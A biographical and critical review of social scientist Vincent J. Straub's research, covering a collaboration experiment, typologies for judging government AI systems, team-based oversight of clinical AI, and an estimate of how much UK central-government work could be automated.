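# Vincent J. Straub: career and research on AI in government

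## Training, posts and early research

Vincent J. Straub is a social scientist who has written mainly on how governments use artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, on health and genetics. He is a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford and previously worked in the public policy programme of the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI. There he was lead author of papers on how to describe and judge government AI systems, and of an estimate of how much of the UK government's paperwork AI could take over.

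Straub is based at the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, part of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Population Health. According to the centre's profile, *Vincent Straub*, his thesis examines how genetics and life circumstances shape risky behaviour and health inequalities, and he still works on AI governance and public policy. The department's page, also titled *Vincent Straub*, lists him as a DPhil (PhD) student with publications running into 2026. He has also written for *Nature*, *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, and has shown work as a multimedia artist at Tate Modern in London and the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam.

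### Posts before the doctorate

Straub first worked for Nesta, the UK innovation foundation, and then became a research assistant at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology. The Journal of Information Warfare's author note on him lists his interests at that time as cybersecurity, decision-making, the societal implications of AI, and computational social science, the study of social behaviour using large digital datasets and computer methods.

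Straub next worked as a research assistant in the Institute of Biology at Humboldt University of Berlin. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in the United States gives him that title on its page for a survey project he led. Though a social scientist, he probably worked on animal tracking at the institute, since the code he publishes on GitHub, a site for sharing software, includes a library for processing the recorded tracks of moving animals and a dashboard for monitoring such tracking daily.

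At the Turing, he began researching government. His entry in a computer-science bibliography, *Vincent J. Straub*, lists at least five papers from 2023 and 2024, including a framework for AI in government, a review of how public bodies use algorithms to allocate resources, and the automation estimate.

The affiliations on Straub's papers may not show where he was working at the time. The March 2024 automation estimate lists both the Turing and Oxford, the university of his doctorate. A survey paper from October 2024 lists those two and Humboldt. Authors often list both the institution where they did the work and their current one, so these lists don't show that he held several jobs at once.

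### The Turing's public policy programme

Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu founded the programme in 2018, and Dorobantu (2022), in *Rethink government with AI*, dates the launch to May of that year. They began by meeting hundreds of policymakers to find out where research would be most useful. Dorobantu justified the programme on the grounds that governments struggle to evaluate the work they contract out to private providers, that past IT disasters have made officials wary, and that independent academics therefore have a duty to help. In an interview with UKAuthority, a news outlet on public-sector technology, Dorobantu said the programme aimed to use data science and AI to inform policy, to improve public services, to build ethical foundations for both, and to contribute to the policy that governs the technology. The programme then had about 50 researchers. It was funded through the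 Turing, which draws on public funders such as UK Research and Innovation, and this funding allowed it to do some projects for government bodies free of charge.

Much of the group's early reputation came from the guidance it wrote. A job advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate, AI for Government*, credits the group with the UK government's official guide to ethical and safe AI in the public sector, written with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service. With the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the group also wrote the first guidance from any UK regulator on explaining decisions that AI assists. When local authorities were trying to use AI to predict which children were at risk of harm, Dorobantu told UKAuthority that neither the data nor the tools were good enough, because minorities are over-represented in the records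 and the records capture signs of danger in a family but not its strengths.

In May 2026 the Alan Turing Institute still had web pages for the programme, but the newest item under "impact" was from February 2025. Public policy was not among the institute's four headline research areas, which were defence and national security, environment and sustainability, health, and fundamental research. The programme seems to have become less prominent within the institute, though an ageing web page is weak evidence that its work has stopped.

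Straub's co-authors on the government papers came largely from this group. Margetts directed the programme while also holding a chair at Oxford as Professor of Society and the Internet, according to the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. Jonathan Bright, a political scientist, left the faculty of the Oxford Internet Institute and in 2022 became the Turing's Head of AI for Public Services, leading a team that studies how AI is changing government and how this affects the services citizens receive. Saba Esnaashari, who trained in computer science and economics, was a data scientist in that team, according to her conference speaker profile from Terrapinn. Deborah Morgan combined work at the Turing with doctoral research at the University of Bath. Fellow researchers Youmna Hashem and John Francis worked with Straub on the automation estimate. Straub, Bright and Margetts all had posts at the Oxford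 Internet Institute, as did both of Straub's partners on the experiment described next.

### An experiment on working in pairs

Straub's most substantial early paper, *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks*, tests the proverb that two heads are better than one. He wrote it with Milena Tsvetkova of the London School of Economics and Taha Yasseri of University College Dublin. They first released it as a preprint (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2020), and the journal *Collective Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2023 (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2023). According to the published version, Tsvetkova and Yasseri designed and ran the experiment, and Yasseri also designed the analysis, secured the funding and supervised the project. Straub analysed the data and drafted the paper.

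The task came from WildCam Gorongosa, a project on Zooniverse, the largest online platform for citizen science (research in which members of the public do part of the work). Motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique photograph passing animals, and volunteers label the pictures. Each picture required five judgements: whether an animal was there, how many there were, what they were doing, whether any were young, and which of 52 options described the species. Average accuracy fell by nearly half from the easiest judgement to the hardest, which was identifying the species.

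The experimenters recruited 195 people from the general public through an Oxford laboratory and paid them £18 each. None reported expertise in zoology, and 40% reported almost no knowledge of it. Everyone first practised alone for 30 minutes. The experimenters randomly assigned 97 people to "targeted" training on pictures of eight similar-looking antelope species, such as kudu, nyala and impala. The other 98 received "general" training on animals that are easier to tell apart, including baboons, lions and warthogs.

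Everyone then took a 45-minute test with the antelope pictures. Forty-nine people worked alone, and the other 146 formed 73 pairs of strangers. In 24 pairs both partners had general training, in 23 both had targeted training, and in 26 they had one of each. Partners shared a screen and had to agree on every answer, which one of them, picked at random, entered. Nobody was told during the test whether an answer was right. Straub and colleagues used the combined labels of at least 25 earlier Zooniverse volunteers per picture as the answer key.

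They scored performance in three ways. If a person or pair labels *N* pictures in *t* minutes and gets *C* of them right, then

- pace is *N*/*t*, the number of pictures per minute;
- accuracy is *C*/*N*, the share that are right;
- efficiency is *C*/*t*, the number of right answers per minute.

Efficiency is therefore speed multiplied by accuracy, so a group can score poorly by being slow or by being wrong. The paper compares the change in each score between the first ten minutes of training and the last fifteen minutes of the test. For accuracy, a pair's starting point was the average of its two members' scores. For speed and efficiency, it was the sum, so a pair registered a gain only if it beat the combined early output of its members working separately.

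In species identification, people with targeted training improved most when they worked alone. Their accuracy rose by 41% (the main text of the preprint gives 40%), compared with 24% for pairs in which both members had the same training.

| Group | Number in the test | Change in pace (pictures per minute) | Gain in species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, alone | 25 people | +1.65 | 41% |
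| Targeted training, in pairs | 23 pairs | +0.82 | 24% |
| Mixed pairs, measured from the targeted member's start | 26 pairs | +0.57 | 29% |

The gap between 41% and 24% is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the gap between lone individuals and mixed pairs is not (p = 0.134).

People with only general training, by contrast, did not benefit from a partner with the same training, and those who worked alone ended up with 0.78 more correct answers per minute than such pairs. They did benefit from a partner with targeted training. Measured from the starting score of their less prepared member, these mixed pairs gained 37% more in accuracy than lone individuals with general training and 55% more than general pairs. The preprint's supplement swaps these two comparison groups, but mixed pairs gained more than both in either version. On the four easier judgements, working in pairs made no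 clear difference to accuracy.

Straub and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of coordination consistently outweigh the advantage of having a partner, except when accuracy on the hardest task matters most and one partner knows more than the other. They advise managers to train people individually and let them work alone, but to build mixed teams when accuracy matters more than output and specialised training isn't available. They write that putting two trained experts on the same job is likely to waste resources.

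Because people were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, the differences between groups are unlikely to come from the sort of person who prefers company. The conclusion about efficiency is firmer for novices than for experts, since the differences in efficiency among the groups with targeted training were small enough to be chance (p = 0.171 in the supplement to the preprint). The p-values were also deliberately left uncorrected for the number of comparisons, which calls for some caution with a result like p = 0.026 from a few dozen people and pairs. Because the analysis used summed starting scores, the results on speed concern the best use of two people's time and do not show that a pair takes longer over a picture than one person does.

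The larger doubt is whether these findings apply more widely. The experiment's "experts" had half an hour's practice on antelopes. The pairs were strangers who had 45 minutes together and could not split up the job, which is what most working teams do first. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one type of task, though they expect the findings to apply to similar work that mixes perception with general knowledge. They suggest several reasons why pairs did poorly: the more confident partner may have prevailed when wrong, partners may have given each other's views equal weight out of politeness, or they may have had too little time to talk. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. It provides good evidence that two people who must agree on every picture can do worse than one, but very little evidence about offices where colleagues have known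 each other for years.

### Cyberterrorism and experiments on social media

While at the Oxford Internet Institute, Straub also wrote about how to define cyberterrorism. *Beyond kinetic harm and towards a dynamic conceptualization of cyberterrorism* appeared as a preprint in December 2020 and later in the *Journal of Information Warfare*. "Kinetic" harm is physical harm, such as that caused by a bomb. Straub argued that the term cyberterrorism was still confused after more than two decades of debate. He reviewed how it had developed and which expert communities had shaped it, then proposed a new definition that treats cyberterrorism as more abstract and harder to predict or isolate, and that changes how much harm an act must cause to qualify. The article is a literature review that ends with a conceptual proposal and offers no new data on attacks. Straub used the same form again at the Turing.

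The project he led from Berlin did collect data. Social scientists increasingly run field experiments on social media, often without users' knowledge. They send private messages, reply to posts or operate fake accounts to see how users' behaviour changes. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) argue that ethics boards are poorly equipped to judge such studies because the boards' forms date from laboratory research, and that researchers should find out what users think.

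They surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. About 85% were at least slightly aware that academics use social media data. Fewer believed that researchers had created fake accounts (66%), sent private messages (52%) or posted publicly on users' profiles (43%). Respondents then read short descriptions of four published experiments and on the whole found them somewhat acceptable. Liberals were 0.37 points more favourable than conservatives on a five-point scale. When asked what would determine their level of concern, 38% of respondents rated participants' awareness of the study as extremely important, compared with 21% for the type of data and 11% for the length of data collection. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* concludes that users want to be told about the research, and care about this more than about its purpose or impact.

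The survey is a useful first measurement, but its sample was narrow. Participants came from an online panel, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by two to one. The authors had not preregistered the political comparison, and they call for further work to replicate it. The awareness figures are also less reliable than they look, because participants were asked which methods they *thought* academics had used, so a suspicious guess counts the same as knowledge. In February 2025, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that the bars in the chart of those figures had been interchanged, and they replaced the chart. Telling users beforehand that they are in an experiment may also change the behaviour that researchers want to observe, a problem the survey leaves to ethics boards.

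## Concepts for describing and judging AI in government

At the Turing, Straub studied the terms researchers and officials use to discuss government AI. He was lead author of two papers and co-author of a third. All three rest on literature reviews and argument, and none tests a working system. The main paper, *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022), argues that the disciplines studying government AI have developed separate vocabularies and rarely build on one another's work. The preprint dates from October 2022. A heavily revised version, *Artificial intelligence in government* (2023), appeared in *Government Information Quarterly* in November 2023.

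Part of the problem is that disciplines emphasize different aspects of AI. Scholars of public administration ask how much discretion a system leaves to officials, computer scientists measure its accuracy, and philosophers ask whether it does harm. Researchers also use "comprehensibility", "intelligibility" and "understandability" almost interchangeably. Straub and colleagues object that existing typologies tend to look at AI from one side. For example, they fault one typology of "political AI systems" for covering autonomy and transparency but leaving out bias and fairness. As a result, they argue, governments struggle to know which principles to put first.

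Straub and his co-authors define an AI system as a data-driven, machine-based system that can complete a specific cognitive task with some autonomy and ability to learn. A government AI system also includes the people who work with the software and the rules they work under, so the same model could be part of a good system in one department and a bad one in another.

### Mapping the terms

In the preprint, the authors manually selected 37 core concepts and 70 related terms from influential articles and sorted each into one of three groups. Operational concepts, such as accuracy and robustness, concern how a system functions. Epistemic concepts, such as transparency and explainability, concern what people know about it. Normative concepts, such as fairness and privacy, concern what people are entitled to expect of it. Of the core concepts, 15 were operational, 9 epistemic and 13 normative.

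For the journal version, they used a more systematic method. They started with seven seed articles (papers used as starting points for a search) and 12 search terms, then narrowed 1,000 search results to 99 articles. They drew 990 candidate keywords from these articles and reduced them to 69 concepts. They then built a network of related concepts, with 64 linked concepts and 120 links in five clusters. Each concept in the network connects to just under four others on average.

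### Three dimensions and a grid

From this map Straub and colleagues derive three broad concepts, which they use as dimensions for classifying systems.

**Operational fitness** is the degree to which a system meets codified standards for functioning in its environment and can be expected to outperform other ways of doing the same task. Straub and his co-authors compare it to biological fitness, with the difference that designers create AI systems deliberately and test them against chosen purposes, whereas organisms arise naturally and are tested by their environment.

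**Epistemic alignment** is the degree to which information about a system meets codified standards for sharing knowledge, and to which the people affected know how the system behaves. It provides evidence on whether claims about the system's fitness are justified. Its name in the preprint was "epistemic completeness".

**Normative divergence** is how far a system's behaviour and its consequences depart from formal standards and from what affected people, including developers, officials and citizens, find acceptable. The preprint used the term "normative salience", which made it less obvious that a high score is bad.

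Each dimension has three levels.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational fitness | Basic: meets critical benchmarks on core standards, especially effectiveness | Intermediate: exceeds those benchmarks, especially on effectiveness and safety | Advanced: meets or exceeds benchmarks on all standards, including reliability, usability and adaptability |
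| Epistemic alignment | Nominal: meets core benchmarks, especially on transparency, but knowledge is incomplete | Dispersed: exceeds core benchmarks, but some affected groups know more than others | Uniform: meets all standards, and all affected groups have complete knowledge |
| Normative divergence | Low: consistently follows formal standards and matches people's views of acceptable behaviour | Moderate: consistently follows formal standards, but people's views vary | High: does not consistently follow formal standards |

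Three levels on three dimensions give a grid of 27 possible types (3 × 3 × 3).

To see how the grid works, suppose a benefits agency trains a model on past claims to estimate whether new applicants qualify for housing support, and caseworkers review the results. The model exceeds the agency's benchmarks for effectiveness and safety but performs poorly when the rules change, so its operational fitness is intermediate. Caseworkers and auditors can see how it reaches its estimates, but applicants receive only a decision letter, so its epistemic alignment is dispersed. The agency complies with equality and data-protection law, but applicants disagree about whether a model should play any part in the decision, so normative divergence is moderate. If auditors then found that the model sometimes broke equality law by rejecting women returning from maternity leave, normative divergence would become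 high, even if overall accuracy had not changed. The agency would have to reassess the other two ratings and might have to change the system.

Straub and colleagues' extreme case is a complex lethal autonomous weapon, such as an armed drone that can search for and kill enemy combatants in a city. They rate it advanced in operational fitness, nominal in epistemic alignment and high in normative divergence. They contrast it with the software that suggests related links on GOV.UK, the UK government's website, which they also rate advanced in operational fitness, but dispersed in epistemic alignment and low in normative divergence. Both systems may contain models that are hard to interpret, but their ratings differ largely because of what the systems do and how people regard them.

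Straub and his co-authors look to technical standards for ways to measure these concepts. International standards bodies have documents on the robustness of neural networks and on classification performance, and the UK has an Algorithmic Transparency Standard. Standards for normative divergence are much scarcer, because norms change and differ from place to place. Straub and his co-authors suggest that governments consult affected people before adopting a system and keep assessing it afterwards because AI systems change over time.

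The framework also extends to autonomous AI agents, which pursue goals through a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. Operational fitness compares a system with "other agents", whether human or artificial, and the authors call for "species-fair" comparisons that allow for the different constraints on people and machines. They argue that the machine parts of a system probably cannot count as legal agents, so accountability may only make sense when applied to human operators. They therefore accept that normative divergence may not always be measurable.

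### Weaknesses in the typology

The journal version samples only highly cited articles, and its list of concepts omits fairness and interpretability, two central terms that were in the preprint's hand-made list. The omission is awkward because the authors had criticised someone else's typology for ignoring fairness. They argue in the preprint that the map is meant to detect the dominant trends in the literature, not to prescribe which concepts people should study. The journal version does discuss fairness under standards for normative divergence, but the authors added it there from their own knowledge of the field rather than from the keyword search.

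The number of dimensions was not calculated from the network either, since the network has five clusters and the typology has three dimensions. The preprint had already sorted its terms into operational, epistemic and normative groups, with labels inspired by work in public administration, computer security and moral philosophy. The network therefore cannot be the source of the threefold division, though it may have helped to refine it. Straub and his co-authors describe the typology's purpose as primarily conceptual. A classification can be useful without emerging from data, but different assessors need to be able to use it and place the same system in the same position. Straub and his co-authors placed the examples themselves, using surveys of public attitudes where possible and their own interpretation otherwise, so the examples cannot show whether others would agree.

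People would find it hard to agree on when some of the levels apply. Epistemic alignment combines how much people know about a system with how evenly they share that knowledge, so a system everyone knows equally little about fits only loosely under "nominal". A lawful system that everyone dislikes has no obvious level of normative divergence, because "moderate" requires views to vary. The definition of operational fitness includes outperforming the alternatives, but its three levels mention only benchmarks.

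The grid also has no category for systems that don't work. Straub and colleagues assume that a system without basic operational fitness will be withdrawn, and they cite a study in which half of the decisions to pause or cancel automated systems related to concerns about effectiveness. But governments do deploy systems that fail. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners with local rules. The city launched it without enough specialist testing, and it frequently gave unlawful advice, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A scheme for judging government AI needs a category for failing systems that remain in use, since they are among those most in need of judgement.

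### The relational problem

In March 2023 the group wrote about the three-part division for a different audience, the researchers who attend AIES and FAccT, the two leading conferences on the social and ethical effects of AI. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) is a position paper, which argues for a view and reports no new data.

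Straub and colleagues use the term "relational problem" for two failings: researchers lack agreed definitions, and they do not make clear how their concepts relate to one another. Fairness is the main example. A machine-learning researcher may treat it as a formula for comparing a model's results across groups, while others regard it as a property of legal and social institutions that software cannot have by itself. When the formula dominates, researchers tend to overlook questions about welfare or who deserves priority. Straub and colleagues cite an analysis of four years of FAccT papers that found an outsized focus on quantitative fairness work at the expense of wider policy questions.

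Their remedy is a checklist built on the operational, epistemic and normative domains. A researcher chooses the concepts in each domain that matter for the system being studied, then picks methods for assessing them. In a short version presented at a European workshop that June, Straub, Morgan and colleagues gave as examples classification accuracy for the operational domain, documentation checklists for the epistemic and algorithmic impact assessments for the normative. Researchers can use the framework for a single application (micro), a set of similar applications (meso) or all AI in public institutions (macro).

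The choice of methods depends on the setting. For a tool that suggests links on a local government website, Straub and colleagues think documentation and a standard report on the model may be enough. If a national health service used similar software to recommend medication, it might also need rules requiring a person to check the output. Some concepts fit in more than one domain. Accountability may be operational or normative, depending on whether one defines it as a function of the system or as a duty that only humans can bear.

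The diagnosis is plausible but hard to separate from competing explanations. Some critics the paper cites attribute the same narrowness to corporate conflicts of interest and to the concentration of power among elite universities, technology companies and highly cited researchers. The authors accept that such pressures influence what people study, and claim only that unsettled terminology is part of the cause. If money and prestige matter more, a shared framework will change little. The framework also sorts concepts without stating how they relate, for instance whether making a model easier to interpret makes it less accurate. The authors call it a first step, and their ten open questions include how to measure the strength of relations between concepts and how much people must agree on which domain a concept belongs to.

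### Oversight by teams

The third paper, by Morgan, Hashem and colleagues including Straub (2023), is about the people around an AI system. Many rules for AI require a "human in the loop", a person who can check the output and step in to prevent harm. *'Team-in-the-loop'* argues that this misdescribes how professionals oversee serious decisions.

Morgan and colleagues use the Institutional Analysis and Development framework of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how groups govern themselves through rules. Ostrom's "rules in use" are the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job, written or not. They fall into seven types. Morgan and colleagues apply each type to clinical oversight in the National Health Service in England and Wales and ask what AI might change.

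| Type of rule | Clinical oversight now | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Position: which roles exist | Roles run from trainee to consultant, and legal liability follows the role | Hospitals need data specialists in senior roles, but few hold them |
| Boundary: who may enter or leave | Doctors need licences and must complete set training | Automating junior tasks may remove the practice that future overseers need |
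| Aggregation: how the group decides | Several specialists and the patient contribute, and one named consultant is responsible | Deference to a recommendation may close off options too early |
| Information: who knows what | Senior doctors question juniors about their reasoning | Clinicians may receive more information than they can use |
| Payoff: rewards and penalties | Supervising well helps careers, and failures can bring sanctions | Staff have less incentive to "train" software than a junior colleague |
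| Scope: which outcomes are allowed | National guidance and budgets limit treatment | A clash between doctor and software raises questions of liability |
| Choice: what a person may do | Seniors give trusted juniors more freedom | Software may suggest new options while its own role remains unclear |

Under the definition of oversight that Morgan and colleagues adopt, the decision-maker must share an awareness of the situation and have enough information when intervention is needed. Oversight in a hospital therefore calls for a team, because no individual gathers all of this alone. A consultant tests a junior doctor's recommendation by asking what lies behind it, other specialists contribute what they know, and each may remain liable for their own part of a joint decision. Professional regulators also impose training requirements and discipline. An AI system does not answer questions as a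 colleague does, and its mistakes may come from flawed data or from a gradual loss of accuracy that nobody on the ward can see. Assigning one person to oversee it would leave out most of the checks hospitals now rely on.

Morgan and colleagues suggest their method as a way for organisations to map the context in which they will use an AI system, a task set out in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They present the clinical case as a high-level example, drawn mainly from existing literature, and call for empirical research. They argue convincingly that oversight in hospitals is collective, but they don't show that teams catch more AI errors than individuals do. They also cite evidence that hierarchy can stop junior doctors from speaking up. Straub's experiment, in which pairs often did worse than people working alone, is another reason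 to test whether teams do better, although strangers labelling photographs are a poor model of a clinical team.

Policy has not moved far in this direction. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, but doubts that it keeps accountability intact. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) uses Ostrom's work to design rules under which populations of AI agents could cooperate. Morgan and colleagues instead use it to study the rules that already govern the people around a system, which is the more immediate problem for a hospital or a benefits office.

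### Later classifications

Straub continued to press for a common language after leaving for his doctorate. In *Unite the study of AI in government*, a two-page piece published in *AI & Society* more than a year after the earlier journal article, Straub and Bright (2025) restate the relational problem and recommend the three dimensions as examples of the concepts the field needs. They also write that the field still lacks an accepted typology and that a unified one will need contributions from several disciplines.

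Other researchers have cited the typology without adopting it. In *AI-Driven Innovation and Collaboration in Public Services*, Chaves, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) mention its three dimensions in one sentence of their literature review, then call for "more robust classification structures" and build their own. They grouped 103 published cases of AI in public services by features such as the type of application, the problem it addresses and the government function it supports. Because they began with actual uses, their taxonomy can show where governments use AI, for example in health, economic affairs and public order. Unlike Straub's grid, it was not designed to rate how well a given system performs or whether the public accepts it.

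A stronger challenge comes from Rystrøm and colleagues, who sort systems by technology. They propose five classes:

- hand-coded systems, whose rules people write;
- glass-box systems, which learn rules that experts can inspect;
- black-box systems, whose learned rules resist inspection;
- general-purpose systems, such as large language models;
- agentic systems, which act on their environment over time.

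A technical difference justifies a separate class only if it changes what people can do, such as contest a decision or audit its logic. The authors argue that existing taxonomies group systems that raise different problems or separate systems that raise the same ones. In a sample of 91 influential papers on AI in public administration, they found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate a study of another, and that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

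This criticism partly applies to Straub's typology, although they do not direct it at his in particular. The grid could give the same rating to a simple statistical model and a language model, even though an official would need different methods to audit them. Rystrøm and colleagues' scheme is also easier to apply, since four questions place a system in a class and public information is usually enough to answer them. Straub's requires benchmarks, documentation and evidence of public opinion. But an official who knows that a system is a black box still does not know whether it works or whether people will accept it. The two schemes are best used in sequence, so that an official first uses the technical class to choose which tests to run and then records the results on the three dimensions.

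This framework is hardest to apply to agentic systems. Rystrøm and colleagues report that no current evaluation accurately measures how well such systems perform administrative tasks, so there is little basis for rating their operational fitness. They also argue that oversight must shift from checking decisions afterwards to monitoring and intervening while the system runs. Straub and colleagues also call for continuous assessment, but a single position on a grid describes a system at one moment, and an agent's behaviour may change from one task to the next.

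## Measuring how much government work AI could automate

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) examined where UK central government could use AI. They counted its dealings with the public and estimated what share of them software could largely handle. Earlier research on the size of government had mostly measured budgets or followed one or two procedures in detail. This study instead counts transactions, defined as digitally recorded exchanges of information, money, permission or goods between a government body and a member of the public or a business.

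Straub collected the existing data, designed the study's central index and ran the analysis. Bright and Francis built the model that fills gaps in the data, and all eight authors helped code the services.

### Counting the transactions

The UK government has no official public list of its services, so the team took the names of 377 services, run by 57 central government bodies, from an unofficial list that civil servants working on digital services maintain. Data on how often people use each service was harder to find, because the government published transaction volumes on a "Performance Platform" only until 2017. The team obtained volumes for 118 services by matching names against the platform, older records going back to 2012 and, in a few cases, figures they found online.

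For the other 259, they predicted each service's volume with a statistical model called a regression, using visits to the service's webpage and the type of service. The model has an R² of 0.81, meaning it accounts for about 81% of the variation in the data. They suggest that government could use web visits as an inexpensive substitute for the transaction counts it stopped publishing.

The 377 services handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million come from one service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", partly because number-plate cameras and insurers query it automatically. The median service handles about 44,000. To find the work that takes up officials' time, the researchers reviewed all 377 by hand and picked out 201 decision-based services, in which an official has to make a decision, such as whether to issue a passport.

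| Group of services | Number of services | Transactions a year |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 377 | 965 million |
| Decision-based | 201 | 143 million |
| Decision-based, at least 75% routine tasks | 149 | about 120 million |
| Decision-based, at least 90% routine tasks | 70 | 90 to 99 million |

The last row gives a range because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives both "roughly 90 million" and 69% of the total, but 69% of 143 million is 99 million.

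Straub and colleagues point out that only 99 million of the 965 million transactions come from the regression, so errors in it hardly affect the total. That is true of the total, which the vehicle-tax check dominates. But the paper doesn't show how much of the 143 million comes from the regression, and it could be a good part. Most of the busiest services have known volumes, though these figures are mostly from 2017 or earlier.

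The count also leaves out most of what the state does. It covers new applications but not the maintenance of existing arrangements. For example, it includes the 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the almost 1.4 million existing claims. It also excludes local councils, the police and the health service. The researchers are confident that a full count would reach tens of billions, but concede that they cannot demonstrate it.

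### The automatability index

The method comes from labour economics. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over routine tasks most easily, because programmers can write down the rules for them. Later researchers used the share of routine tasks in an occupation to estimate how much of it machines could do. Straub and his colleagues apply the same idea to government services. They treat each service as a set of tasks, so they don't have to assume that AI would replace whole jobs.

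At least one author examined each service's webpage and guidance, followed the steps an applicant takes, and inferred what officials must do in response. They then chose matching tasks from the 193 in the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Each task is either routine (cognitive or manual) or non-routine (analytic, interactive or manual). The average service has 7.1 tasks. Clerical tasks are the most common, with verifying information and filing records each appearing in more than 100 services.

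If a service has *R* routine tasks and *N* non-routine ones, its raw score is

(*R* − *N*) / (*R* + *N*),

which runs from −1 (nothing routine) to 1 (everything routine). Adding 1 and halving the result gives a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled index is then simply *R* / (*R* + *N*), the share of tasks that are routine.

Suppose a licence application involves six routine tasks, such as checking a form and updating a record, and two non-routine ones, such as interviewing the applicant and weighing an unusual circumstance. The raw score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, which becomes 0.75 after rescaling. This equals the threshold for "highly automatable", taken from earlier studies.

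Of the 201 decision-based services, 149 reach the threshold, and 66 consist entirely of routine tasks. Because busier services tend to score well, those 149 account for 84% of the 143 million transactions. All 20 services run by the two driving agencies reach the threshold. Benefits, childcare and national security score lowest among the topics. Appealing against a visa or immigration decision is the least automatable service, with about 38% of its tasks routine, according to PublicTechnology's *More than four in five government transactions ripe for automation* (2024).

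Each service has so few tasks that one coder's judgement can decide whether it passes. If the coder in the licence example reclassified a single routine task, the score would fall to 0.625 and the service would fail. The 84% figure is less sensitive to such changes, because most of the volume is in services that are at least 90% routine, and a service with four or more tasks, all routine, would still pass if one were reclassified. A mistake repeated across many services would affect the figure more. The coders saw the applicant's side of each service and did not work with the officials who run it, so they could easily have missed the same hidden step, such as a fraud check, in many services.

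### The savings sum

The paper's best-known figure follows from a short calculation:

- 84% of 143 million is about 120 million highly automatable transactions;
- one minute saved on each is 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours;
- a full-time working year is 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,693 hours;
- 2 million hours divided by 1,693 is about 1,200 working years.

The abstract describes this as the result of saving a minute on every "complex transaction", but the calculation includes only the highly automatable ones. A minute saved on each of the 143 million would total about 1,400 years.

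The one-minute saving is an assumption. Straub and colleagues had no data on how long any transaction takes, and chose a small number to show that even a modest saving adds up. A two-minute saving would give 2,400 working years, and a ten-second saving would give 200. The 1,200 working years are equivalent to about a quarter of 1% of the roughly 500,000 civil servants the paper cites. This figure is less dramatic than "84%", but the calculation supports it better.

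### The rating for generative AI

The index treats non-routine work as hard to automate, an assumption that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had weakened by 2024. Straub and Hashem therefore designed a second measure, which grades a service as having no, low, medium or high potential for generative AI. The grade depends on the tasks involved, how officials organise the work and what tools they use. They applied the measure to 20 services that scored below 0.75 on the index and that the government had made a priority. They rated 14 as having medium potential and one, registering a rented property as exempt from minimum energy-efficiency standards, as having high potential.

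They conclude that generative AI makes more automation possible than the routine share implies. The rating doesn't fully support this, because by design it doesn't distinguish between software that takes over a task and software that helps a person do it. It also covers only 20 of the 52 services below the threshold and predates agents that can operate a computer for their users, which major AI companies began releasing in autumn 2024.

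### Technical potential and real savings

The most serious gap is that Straub and colleagues could not measure how much of the work was already automated. Every service in the sample appears on the government's website, and an online service may perform some of the routine steps, such as saving a completed form to a database, without any official. If software already handles much of the 120 million, fewer minutes remain than the sum implies.

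The index also can't separate AI from ordinary programming. A task counts as routine if someone could write explicit rules for it, and such a task may not need a system that learns from data. The services with the highest scores could therefore be the ones that need AI least. This may not matter to a department deciding what to automate, since a database that works is as good as an AI model, but it makes "AI" in the paper's title less precise than it looks.

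The index also gives every task equal weight. In the licence example, the two non-routine tasks might take an hour and the other six only five minutes in total. Automating those six would then save at most five minutes, even though the service is rated "highly automatable". The authors acknowledge this and recommend further work with the staff who deliver services. Official data on working time could help. *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a pilot study by the Office for National Statistics in which public-sector workers record their activities in an online diary over two 24-hour periods.

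Services also change quickly. Many on the list were only a few years old, created because of the pandemic or Britain's departure from the European Union, while Universal Credit, the reformed welfare benefit, had replaced others. The paper therefore concludes that government should automate general procedures, such as confirming an identity, instead of building a system for each service. This is probably the paper's most useful advice, and it does not depend on the one-minute assumption.

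### How officials and the press used the figures

The paper appears to have remained a preprint, although reviewers for two academic meetings in 2023 commented on the research. It still reached a wide audience. A government spokesperson told PublicTechnology that ministers welcomed the findings and were looking for ways to automate more services. Bright told reporters that cutting a minute from each transaction would save "hundreds of thousands of hours" a year, which is less than the paper's figure of 2 million.

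Some of the coverage instead overstated the findings. PublicTechnology reported that 84% of the services were easy to automate, but that figure is for transactions, and the figure for services is 74%. The headline of NDTV's *From Passport Processing To Registering To Vote* gave it as 84% of government jobs, although the paper expressly denies that AI could directly replace the staff concerned. In Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*, Jon Richards of the public-service union Unison accepted that automating repetitive work might free staff to deal with the public, but warned employers against using AI as an excuse for redundancies.

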